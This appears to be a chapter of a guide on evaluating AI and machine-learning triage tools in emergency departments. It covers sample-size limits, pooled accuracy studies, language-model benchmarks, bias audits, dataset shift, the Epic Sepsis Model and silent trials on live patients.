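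It is difficult to show that a tool is safe by testing it on a small number of critically ill patients. If a tool truly misses 1% of such patients, the chance that it misses none of 300 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So if an evaluator sees no misses among 300, a miss rate of 1% or more is unlikely by the usual one-in-twenty standard. In general, zero misses among *n* patients leaves a possible miss rate of up to about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 patients and 10% for 30.

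A perfect score on a handful of emergencies is very weak evidence that a tool catches them reliably. If a tool catches 10 out of 10, the usual 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 69% to 100%. A tool that misses almost a third of all emergencies would still catch ten in a row about one time in 40, which is the 2.5% cut-off used at each end of the interval.

If 3% of patients are critically ill, the evaluator needs 10,000 visits to get 300 of them. Getting 300 level 1 patients takes about 100,000 visits at the 0.3% rate that Hinson and colleagues found in Brazil. No expert panel will read that many notes, but it can read every visit in which the tool, the nurse or the outcome indicated danger, plus a random sample of the rest. If it reads 1,000 of 9,000 apparently safe visits, each missed patient it finds there counts as nine. This estimate is less precise than one from a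 full review, and the confidence interval has to reflect that.

### What the pooled studies found

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent large review. It included 27 studies from 2010 to 2025 that used real triage data, but only four were similar enough for the main pooled result. All four tested how well a model identified adult emergency patients who would later need critical care or deteriorate. The pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898).

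The four studies' results differed far more than chance would explain. The reviewers estimate that a similar new study could find an AUC anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. That range is a better guide for a hospital than the narrower interval around the average.

Four studies also compared an AI model directly with conventional triage. The AI model's AUC was higher in all of them, by 0.065 to 0.120. The reviewers could not pool these differences because the studies had not published the necessary variances. The consistent advantage is encouraging, but a higher AUC does not necessarily mean better triage decisions. Conventional triage assigns each patient one of a few levels, while a model can give every patient a slightly different risk. The finer scale produces fewer ties, which can raise the AUC even when the decisions are no better.

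Ashour and colleagues state that AUC does not establish that a model is better at clinically relevant thresholds, improves patient outcomes or is ready for use. A hospital therefore also needs the results at the threshold it plans to use. Ashour and colleagues also found that many of the studies reported calibration poorly and had not tested the model on outside data.

The review also estimates 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. The reviewers calculated these figures from assumptions about thresholds and how common critical illness is, not from observed patients. The ranges are consistent with anywhere from about one to ten extra false alarms for each additional patient found. That is too wide a range for planning staffing, and hospitals should not quote the figures as a measured benefit.

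### Sixteen language models on real visits

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on all 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German university emergency department from October 2023 to February 2024. The models received the information nurses had collected at triage, such as the complaint category and vital signs, and assigned an ESI level. The reference standard was the nurse's level, so the results measure agreement with nurses. The study also excludes patients who came by ambulance, who are often the sickest.

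Quadratic-weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The best result came from instructions that took the model through the triage decision step by step. Benning and colleagues conclude that such instructions seem to matter more than the model's size or design. A hospital should therefore treat the model and its instructions as one product, because the old test result no longer applies if the supplier rewrites the instructions.

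Most of the models were overconfident. The average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy ranged from 10 to 36 percentage points across models. A nurse who sees "95% sure" beside a recommendation would have no way of knowing about this gap. The models also did badly at deciding whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or an urgent care practice, with no kappa above 0.30.

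The output varied substantially between runs in 23% of cases in the reproducibility test. Most accuracy tests would not detect this variation. Suppose a model gives the woman with abdominal pain level 2 in four runs out of five and level 3 in the other. A test that runs each case once will probably record a success, but in live use one in five patients like her would wait. An evaluator should run at least a sample of cases several times and report how often the level changes, especially between levels 2 and 3.

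### ChatGPT Health on written cases

Developers and researchers often use written cases, or vignettes, when they have no suitable records. This is common for tools that patients use at home, because the patient's own words rarely end up in a hospital database. Written cases also let researchers change one detail at a time, but their weakness is that somebody has to choose them.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool between 9 and 11 January 2026, the month it launched. Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results, vital signs and examination findings. The researchers entered each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a statement that might sway the answer,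 and whether the patient had trouble getting to care, which produced 960 responses. In each message, they told the tool to choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask questions first.

Half of the scenarios had a single correct answer, which three physicians had agreed on. These are the results for that half:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
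|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The 35% and 48% are the shares of answers that were correct. They are easy to mistake for failure rates because the paper's abstract lists them directly after the words "most dangerous failures".

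The under-triage figure of 51.6% represents 33 of 64 responses, all about one of two patients. One had an asthma attack that had lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler, and the tool under-triaged that patient in 28 of 32 responses. The other, whom it under-triaged in 5 of 32, had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. After the first round of peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. The tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases.

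Across all six emergencies, the tool under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Both this figure and the 52% depend on the choice of scenarios, so neither estimates how often the product misses emergencies among its users. In the published peer review file, one reviewer pointed out that the tool was not really tested 960 times if the variations hardly changed its answers. For emergencies, the effective sample is closer to six patients than to 192.

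According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, which is designed for follow-up questions. Two of the journal's reviewers also doubted that the messages resembled what real patients would write. According to DHInsights, the researchers replied that the written cases were clear and complete, so the tool was unlikely to do better with real patients' confused accounts.

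Their own data only partly support that reply, because more complete information did not always make the task easier. Among patients who could safely stay at home, the tool was right in 65.6% of responses when it had test results and vital signs, and in only 4.7% when it did not. But it made all five of its errors on the ketoacidosis case when it had test results, and it triaged that patient correctly every time from symptoms alone.

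*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tests the objection. The researchers ran 17 scenarios both in the exam format and as ordinary patient messages with no required answer format, and concluded that the format affects the measured failures. They could not include ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. They used two other language models to assign urgency levels to the free-text answers, and the two models disagreed on about 5% of the answers. The experiment is a good reason to test a tool in the format its users will see, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have recognised the asthma attack.

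It would be wrong to dismiss the asthma result because the sample is small.

The system failed in 28 of 32 responses to the same patient, a repeatable fault that needs fixing and retesting whatever the overall rate. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, notes that the study tested the system at a single point in time, so later versions may do better or worse.

The test also revealed a fault that triage scores would not have shown. ChatGPT Health can display a message directing people to crisis help when they mention suicide. For one patient who described a method, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the case left out test results and in none of the 16 when it included them. Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses, with no sensible pattern. An evaluator should list every output that affects safety and score each one.

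### A correct diagnosis with the wrong urgency

Some of the strongest published results concern diagnosis. In a 2026 study in *Science*, researchers gave an OpenAI model information about 76 emergency patients and compared its diagnoses with those of physicians. The model was correct or close in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55% (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026), a difference of about nine patients.

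The study did not score urgency, so it can't show that the model would put patients in the right order. A triage nurse doesn't need to know whether the woman with abdominal pain has a ruptured ectopic pregnancy or a burst appendix to see that she can't wait. A model can also name the condition correctly and misjudge its urgency, as ChatGPT Health did in one of the ketoacidosis responses when it advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

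### Testing by patient group

A tool can have a good overall result and still fail one group of patients. The simplest check is to calculate under-triage and over-triage separately by age, sex, ethnicity, language and any other characteristic that matters locally. The evaluator should compare patients who truly needed urgent care, since groups differ in how ill they are on arrival.

The sample size problem gets worse when comparing groups of patients. Suppose one patient in ten needs an interpreter, and 3% of those patients are critically ill. To find 300 critically ill patients who need an interpreter, the evaluator would need about 100,000 visits. Most hospitals will have far fewer visits, and should publish the counts and the confidence interval without claiming that the groups are equal.

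The ChatGPT Health study found no significant effect of race. The tool under-triaged in 19 of 112 responses about Black patients and 16 of 112 about White patients. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are compatible with odds of under-triage for Black patients anywhere from about half to more than seven times those for White patients.

Another method is to change one detail in a record and run the tool again. If only the patient's stated race has changed, a different triage level can't be due to a difference in illness. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses this method and reports under-triage and over-triage separately because their consequences differ. *EQUITRIAGE* uses it for gender and leaves out obstetric patients because changing their sex would make no medical sense. The same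 caution applies to many other complaints. Lower abdominal pain in a woman whose period is late could be a complication of pregnancy, so a tool may be right to give her a different level from a man with the same pain.

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center added real outcomes to this method in a test published in October 2026 (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). They took records from emergency departments at Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival. They then asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. With neutral records, all three models chose the right patient at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added details such as a psychiatric history or frequent emergency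 visits.

Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports on 221,556 comparisons. Labelling a patient as a frequent visitor made the model switch away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and caused some harm in every model and dataset. A history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful change.

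The wording result should be interpreted carefully because the paired phrases don't always state the same facts. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These describe different patients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The second patient may well be at greater risk of a serious infection, which makes it more worrying if a model gives that patient lower priority. The models also chose between two patients at a time, which is simpler than ordering a full waiting room.

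A hospital can repeat this test on its own records in a few days. It should first run the unchanged records twice to measure how often the model's answer changes without any edit. If adding a psychiatric history changes the answer equally often, that number of changes is not evidence of bias. The evaluator should also count how many changes raise urgency and how many lower it. A detail that does both equally often is a sign of instability, while one that mostly lowers the urgency assigned to sick patients endangers the patients it describes.

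### Deciding whether to go on

Before it runs the test, the team should write down which results would make it stop. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues did this in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026) for a symptom tool made by their own company, Verily. They locked the tool's version and tested it on 772 invented cases. A simulated patient gave information only when the tool asked for it, which avoids one of the main objections to the ChatGPT Health test. Panels of physicians who could not see the tool's advice set the correct level of care.

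| Error | Limit set in advance | Result | Met the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients under-triaged | Below 5% | 28 of 406 (6.9%) | No |
| Non-urgent patients told to care for themselves | Below 15% | 56 of 305 (18.4%) | No |
| Patients over-triaged | Below 30% | 40 of 364 (11.0%) | Yes |

The confidence interval for the first result runs from 4.6% to 9.8%, so the true rate could be just under the limit. But a limit is useless if the team can argue for an exception after seeing the results. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the tool needed further work on under-triage.

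After a result like that, the tool should not go on to live patients, even silently, until the developers have found and corrected the cause. They then need new test cases, because a tool they have adjusted to fix 28 known errors will do better on those 28. If they believe the test format caused the failure, they should repeat the test in the format users will see.

The limits should also reflect how well the department triages now. In California, nurses assigned a level less urgent than 2 to about a third of the patients who needed a critical intervention. A tool that missed 10% of such patients would be a clear improvement there, but it would be worse than current practice in a department whose nurses miss 5%. The fairest comparison is to score the tool and the nurses on the same patients against the same standard, and to list the patients whom only the tool or only the nurses missed.

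A good result justifies running the tool on live data with its output hidden from staff, but not showing its recommendations to nurses. Evaluators can't tell from the records what information the tool will receive at a busy triage desk or what a nurse will do with its advice.

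## Why performance changes between records and live patients

A triage tool can perform well on last year's records and worse on live patients, even if its code has not changed. The general name for the cause is dataset shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. The term covers several problems that need different fixes. If the test records contained information from after the triage decision, the original result was wrong. If the live feed drops half the vital signs, an engineer needs to fix the feed. If the patients have changed, the developers may have to retrain the model. Once staff act on a tool's recommendations, they change the outcomes that an evaluator later uses to score it.

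Most of the measured cases of this change come from software that warns of infections in hospital patients. These tools use the same kinds of record as a triage tool, but they score each patient many times over hours or days, while a triage tool scores each patient once, within minutes of arrival. The reasons their performance changed therefore apply to triage more than the measured size of the changes does.

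### Information from after the decision

An evaluator who removes every entry timed after triage can still let late information through, because an entry may have both a time of measurement and a time of entry. Suppose a nurse measures the blood pressure of the woman with abdominal pain at 14:02, gets called away, and types it in at 14:40 with the earlier time. In the records, the reading seems to come before a triage decision at 14:05, but a live tool would not have had it by then. The evaluator needs to filter by the time of entry, not the time of measurement. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives backdated vital signs as an example of data that exist in retrospect but not in real time.

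An analyst can expose the fault by moving the cut-off earlier and scoring the tool again. If accuracy collapses once the cut-off falls before staff acted, the tool was relying on the staff's own decisions. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) ran this test on the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used data from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

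| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its predictions could partly reflect that a doctor had already recognised the problem. Researchers call this label leakage, and late entries in triage notes can cause it too.

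An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, probably in part because the scoring method gives each stay the highest score it reached. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for about three and a half days, so many had plenty of time to reach a high score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, and staff had usually acted by then. Early predictions also rest on fewer test results. Leakage may therefore not account for the whole fall, but the model could not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it when a warning could have given staff new information.

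Even a prediction made before the official onset of sepsis can come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. Most tests would count an alert three hours before that point as early, although it would come four hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

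### A live feed that differs from the research extract

Researchers usually work from a cleaned copy of a hospital's records. At the University of Michigan, new entries took between a day and a week to reach the research warehouse. A live tool needs data sooner, so Ötles and colleagues built a separate feed for their model, which estimates each inpatient's daily risk of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They ran the model for a year without showing its scores to staff. Then they extracted the same year's data from the warehouse and reran the model on it.

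| Period | Source of the data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Research warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Research warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |

The live AUC was 0.011 lower than the previous year's. The second and third rows cover the same patients, so their difference isolates the effect of the feed, which lowered the AUC by 0.016. The first and third rows use the same source, so their difference isolates the effect of the change of year, which raised the AUC by 0.005. These effects are small, and chance could explain all of the overall gap, which has a 95% confidence interval of −0.033 to 0.056.

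The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, counting an infection as 1 and no infection as 0, so lower is better. It worsened mainly with the change of year. Only 0.7% of the patients in the live year caught the infection, so a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have scored 0.007. The researchers used each patient's highest score during the stay, which raises the Brier score, but 0.163 still means that the predicted risks were far too high to read as probabilities, a problem that neither the feed nor the year explains.

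Although the AUC changed little, many of the model's inputs differed between the live data and the data warehouse. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed on at least one patient-day, and 20% on more than 1% of patient-days. Differences in medication history affected the AUC most. When Ötles and colleagues replaced the live medication history values with the warehouse values, the AUC for the first half of the year rose from 0.769 to 0.787.

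Some of these differences were engineering faults. The two systems received the same codes for a patient's location in the hospital but processed them differently, which using the same software in both would fix. Other differences came from the way hospitals work. Doctors cancel and change medication orders, and the flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. The team made the model less dependent on such entries by using the medicines nurses had given instead of those doctors had ordered.

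The live feed also failed outright on 10 of 356 days. Forty-six patients had a live score that differed from the warehouse score by more than half the scale, and 41 of them had many days when the feed failed. These patients barely affect an average over 26,864 hospital stays, but a triage nurse would have had no warning of the discrepancies.

Michigan's live data tables were up to eight hours out of date, which is acceptable for a daily infection score, but a triage tool needs its data within a few minutes. An evaluator should list every input that comes from another system, such as previous diagnoses or current medicines, and check how often each one arrives before the nurse decides.

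### A different mix of patients

A model that separates heart attacks from sprained ankles will have an excellent AUC in a department that sees both. If a nearby clinic starts treating the sprains, the remaining patients resemble each other more and are harder to rank. The AUC falls, even though the model estimates the same risk for each remaining patient as before.

New sites also differ in less obvious ways. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for predicting blocked kidneys in infants. Its performance deteriorated when researchers ran it silently on new patients. The new data differed from the original in the infants' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys, and the format of the images. Joshi and colleagues point out that comparing the two groups before the trial could have saved the time and expense.

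Hospitals also record the same illness differently. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the Epic model, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing for sepsis varies between hospitals and between services within a hospital. If billing codes are the reference standard, identical patients can count as having sepsis at one site and not at another. Emergency departments can cause a similar problem by changing the list from which nurses choose a chief complaint. A model trained on "abdominal pain" may not correctly handle a new entry for abdominal pain in early pregnancy.

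An epidemic changes several of these things at once. The Michigan live year fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the hospital opened new units and some existing ones emptied. Yet the monthly AUC differed significantly from the previous year's only in March and May. The infection had been easier to predict in March 2020, as the pandemic began, than in March 2021. Ötles and colleagues found that the pandemic seemed to make prediction easier overall, while calibration got worse, which could not have been seen from the AUC alone.

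Evaluators can check directly for changes by comparing how often each input occurs in the two periods. Ötles and colleagues compared all 8,070 inputs and found 116 significant differences, many of them in medicines and hospital locations. They adjusted for the number of comparisons. Without that adjustment, testing at the usual one-in-twenty level would produce about 400 significant differences by chance even if nothing had changed. A changed input matters only if the model relies on it, so evaluators should start with the inputs that most influence the recommended triage level.

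### Rarer emergencies and false alarms

For example, a hospital might test a tool with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% in an emergency department where 10% of patients are urgent, then install it in a walk-in clinic where 2% are. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients at each site if the sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| | Emergency department | Walk-in clinic |
|---|---|---|
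| Urgent patients | 100 | 20 |
| Urgent patients flagged (85%) | 85 | 17 |
| Non-urgent patients | 900 | 980 |
| Non-urgent patients flagged (10%) | 90 | 98 |
| All flags | 175 | 115 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 15% |

The share of flags that are right is the positive predictive value. With *p* as the proportion of patients who are urgent, it equals

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

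A nurse who responds to a flag finds an urgent patient about half the time in the emergency department, but only roughly one time in seven in the clinic. Nurses in the clinic may start to ignore the tool because most of its flags are false alarms, even though the tool itself has not deteriorated.

The same drop can occur within one hospital when the test included only some of its patients. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers can confirm the disease only in patients who had an ultrasound scan of the heart, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem. If the hospital then runs the model on everyone with a tracing, the disease will be less common than in the test group, and the share of correct flags will differ from the test result. A triage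 test that includes only patients who had blood tests has the same weakness.

The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same at the new site, and often they don't. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the Epic model at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, where 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, specificity was 83% and 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% had sepsis. With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, about 6% of the patients flagged there would have had sepsis. The actual figure was 20%, because specificity at MetroHealth was 96%. More of MetroHealth's cases began in the emergency department, and the model seems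 to detect those more easily. The formula is useful for planning, but a hospital still has to measure the result on its own patients.

### When staff act on the prediction

Suppose that a tool flags 100 out of 1,000 patients as likely to need intensive care. Without early treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the other 900 would be admitted to intensive care. The tool would have an AUC of 0.81, and 40% of its flags would be correct. Now suppose that staff treat the flagged patients immediately and prevent 30 of the 40 admissions. An analyst who later reviewed the records would count those 30 patients as false alarms, so only 10% of the flags would appear correct and the AUC would fall to 0.63.

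A model's predictions can also help cause the outcomes they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for advanced cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients because of the side effects, so it builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those patients. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts poor survival and they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most, and their deaths seem to confirm the model's predictions.

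In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Sixty of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months, so a model that ranks the slow group above the fast group has an AUC of 0.60. If the hospital then stops treating the fast group and only 20 of them survive, the model appears more accurate, with an AUC of 0.71, although 20 more patients have died.

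Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and as harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. Their mathematical setting is deliberately simple. The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, there is one treatment, and before the model arrived the hospital gave that treatment either to everyone or to no one. In this setting, they work out what a change in AUC implies:

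| Policy under the model | Policy before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

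The intensive care example belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy example in the last. An emergency department fits neither exactly, because nurses already treat some high-risk patients early, so the table is not suitable for interpreting a real department's AUC. It does show that a rising AUC is not by itself a sign of success. Even in simulations where the treatment helped patients on average, the researchers found harmful models whose AUC had risen, in some cases by more than 0.1.

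Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after staff start to use it is useless for decisions. Suppose 40% of a group of patients went to intensive care before staff had the model, the model predicts 40%, and 40% still go after staff act on the prediction. Then the staff's actions did not change how many went. A department that treats stable calibration as its goal could end up rewarding a tool that has no effect on outcomes.

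Feedback can also alter the reference standard. A common definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The patient then meets the definition partly because the alert fired. Triage errors can also make another tool look more accurate. If a triage tool wrongly sends a man to the waiting room and he collapses three hours later, an evaluation may count a separate deterioration alert as correct for predicting a collapse that earlier treatment could have prevented.

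One defence is to record what staff did after each flag, including how soon a doctor saw the patient. Using an expert panel as the reference standard also helps, because the panel's judgement doesn't depend on later treatment. In a silent trial, staff don't see the output, which avoids the problem altogether but also means the trial can't measure any benefit.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a gap between a vendor's performance figures and a hospital's. It runs inside Epic Systems' electronic record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The model gives patients a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff to possible sepsis when the score passes a threshold. It is not a triage tool, since it doesn't assign a triage level or decide who should be seen first, but it is useful here because several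 independent teams have tested it on their own patients.

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*; Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At the hospital's threshold, which was within the range Epic had suggested, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83% (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).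 The model alerted staff about nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

Much of the difference came from the reference standard. Singh explained that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and had set its onset at the time a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a definition closer to the one in national quality measures and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. But Epic's definition was unsuitable for a hospital that wanted a warning before clinicians recognised sepsis themselves.

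*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in later outside validations of version 1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest value matches the one Kamran and colleagues found for predictions before treatment. The paper also notes that many researchers score each patient by the highest prediction.

The test closest to triage, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023, of which 5,433 involved sepsis. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert, but this leaves out 1,703 sepsis patients whose alert came at some other time. Including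 them lowers the sensitivity to 10%, or 550 timely alerts among 5,433 patients with sepsis. Another passage gives 1,126 timely alerts, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even with that count about four in five sepsis patients had no timely warning.

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned it, and calculated version 1's scores for the same patients.

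| Source | Version 1 AUC | Version 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own testing | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| University of Michigan, 2018 to 2019 | 0.63 | – |
| Four health systems, 2023 to 2025 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, and this time the vendor's figures roughly agreed with the hospitals'. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, an improvement on version 1. The comparison may somewhat overstate version 2's advantage, because its alerts were live while version 1 ran in the background, so only version 2 could prompt the orders used to define sepsis. But the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

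The alerts remain hard to use. To catch 60% of the cases, one site would have needed a threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. To find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

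Version 2 also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The sensitivity of 60% applies to the remaining 70%, so the model would have given a usable warning for only about 42% of all sepsis patients there. Triage also happens in the first hour, which is a good reason not to cite these AUCs in support of a triage tool.

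Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. A buyer who hears that "the Epic model" has improved should ask which version the hospital runs.

### Tools whose live accuracy held

The live tool most like a triage model is one that St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne built into its emergency department system to predict from the triage note whether a patient would need admission. *Machine learning in clinical practice* (2024) evaluated it on 77,125 visits between January 2021 and August 2022 and concluded that the live tool had become less accurate than the original. Its sensitivity was 73.1% and its specificity 74.3%, which the researchers still considered acceptable for decision support.

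Half of the tool's predictions of admission were right. Together with the other figures, this implies that the hospital admitted about 26% of the patients, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would have matched the tool's overall accuracy of 74%. Accuracy also varied by destination, from 84% for gastroenterology admissions to 34% for psychiatric ones. A hospital with a larger share of psychiatric patients could expect lower overall accuracy from the same software.

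The Michigan infection model is a better example of accuracy that held, at least for ranking patients. Its AUC fell by only 0.011 in a pandemic year, although the share of its flags that were right also fell, from 3.6% to 2.6%. Version 2 of the Epic model is another example, but its live results matched the figures Epic had promised, which came from other hospitals rather than from an earlier test at the same site.

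Both models had learned from the hospital's own past patients before they went live. Ötles and colleagues trained theirs on Michigan admissions from 2013 to 2017, and all four health systems tuned the Epic model on local records. Two examples can't establish that local data made the difference, and Wong and colleagues say they can't tell how version 2 would perform without tuning, because no site ran it that way. Both models could also use laboratory results and update their scores during a patient's stay, while the St Vincent's tool had only the triage note.

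## Running the tool silently on live patients

In a silent trial, the tool scores patients as they arrive, but the staff who treat them never see the results. A faulty tool therefore can't mislead anyone, and the evaluator learns how it performs on the department's real data at the moment a nurse has to decide. Researchers also call this a shadow trial or a silent evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*).

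*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) uses the term "silent deployment" more loosely. At Singapore General Hospital, five nurses and five junior doctors asked a chatbot about care around surgery, but only after they had made each decision themselves. This keeps the chatbot's answer from influencing that decision, but a doctor who reads a good answer about one patient may apply it to the next.

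Language software for emergency departments is still rarely tested on live patients. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) reviews 46 papers, of which one collected its data alongside live care and none reported a tool in use in an emergency department.

### Setting up the trial

As in a test on records, the evaluator first locks the software version, the threshold and, for a language model, the instructions. McCradden and colleagues list choosing thresholds as one use of a silent trial. A hospital can choose the threshold during the trial if it uses only the first few weeks of data to do so and leaves those weeks out of the final results.

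An engineer then connects the tool to the live feed it would use in service. The engineer can check the connection by replaying old data through it and comparing the output with that of the original software. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes this check for a model that estimates the risk of deterioration among children in intensive care in Toronto. The live feed can also expose a badly chosen test group. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes Stanford's system for running models inside its medical records, warns about exclusions that depend on later events. For example, if researchers excluded patients who left before seeing a doctor, a live tool would still have to score them, because nobody knows at triage who will leave.

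The tool's output should go to a separate database that treating staff can't open, and none of it should appear in the medical record or on the department's tracking screen. Someone should check this by logging in as an ordinary triage nurse.

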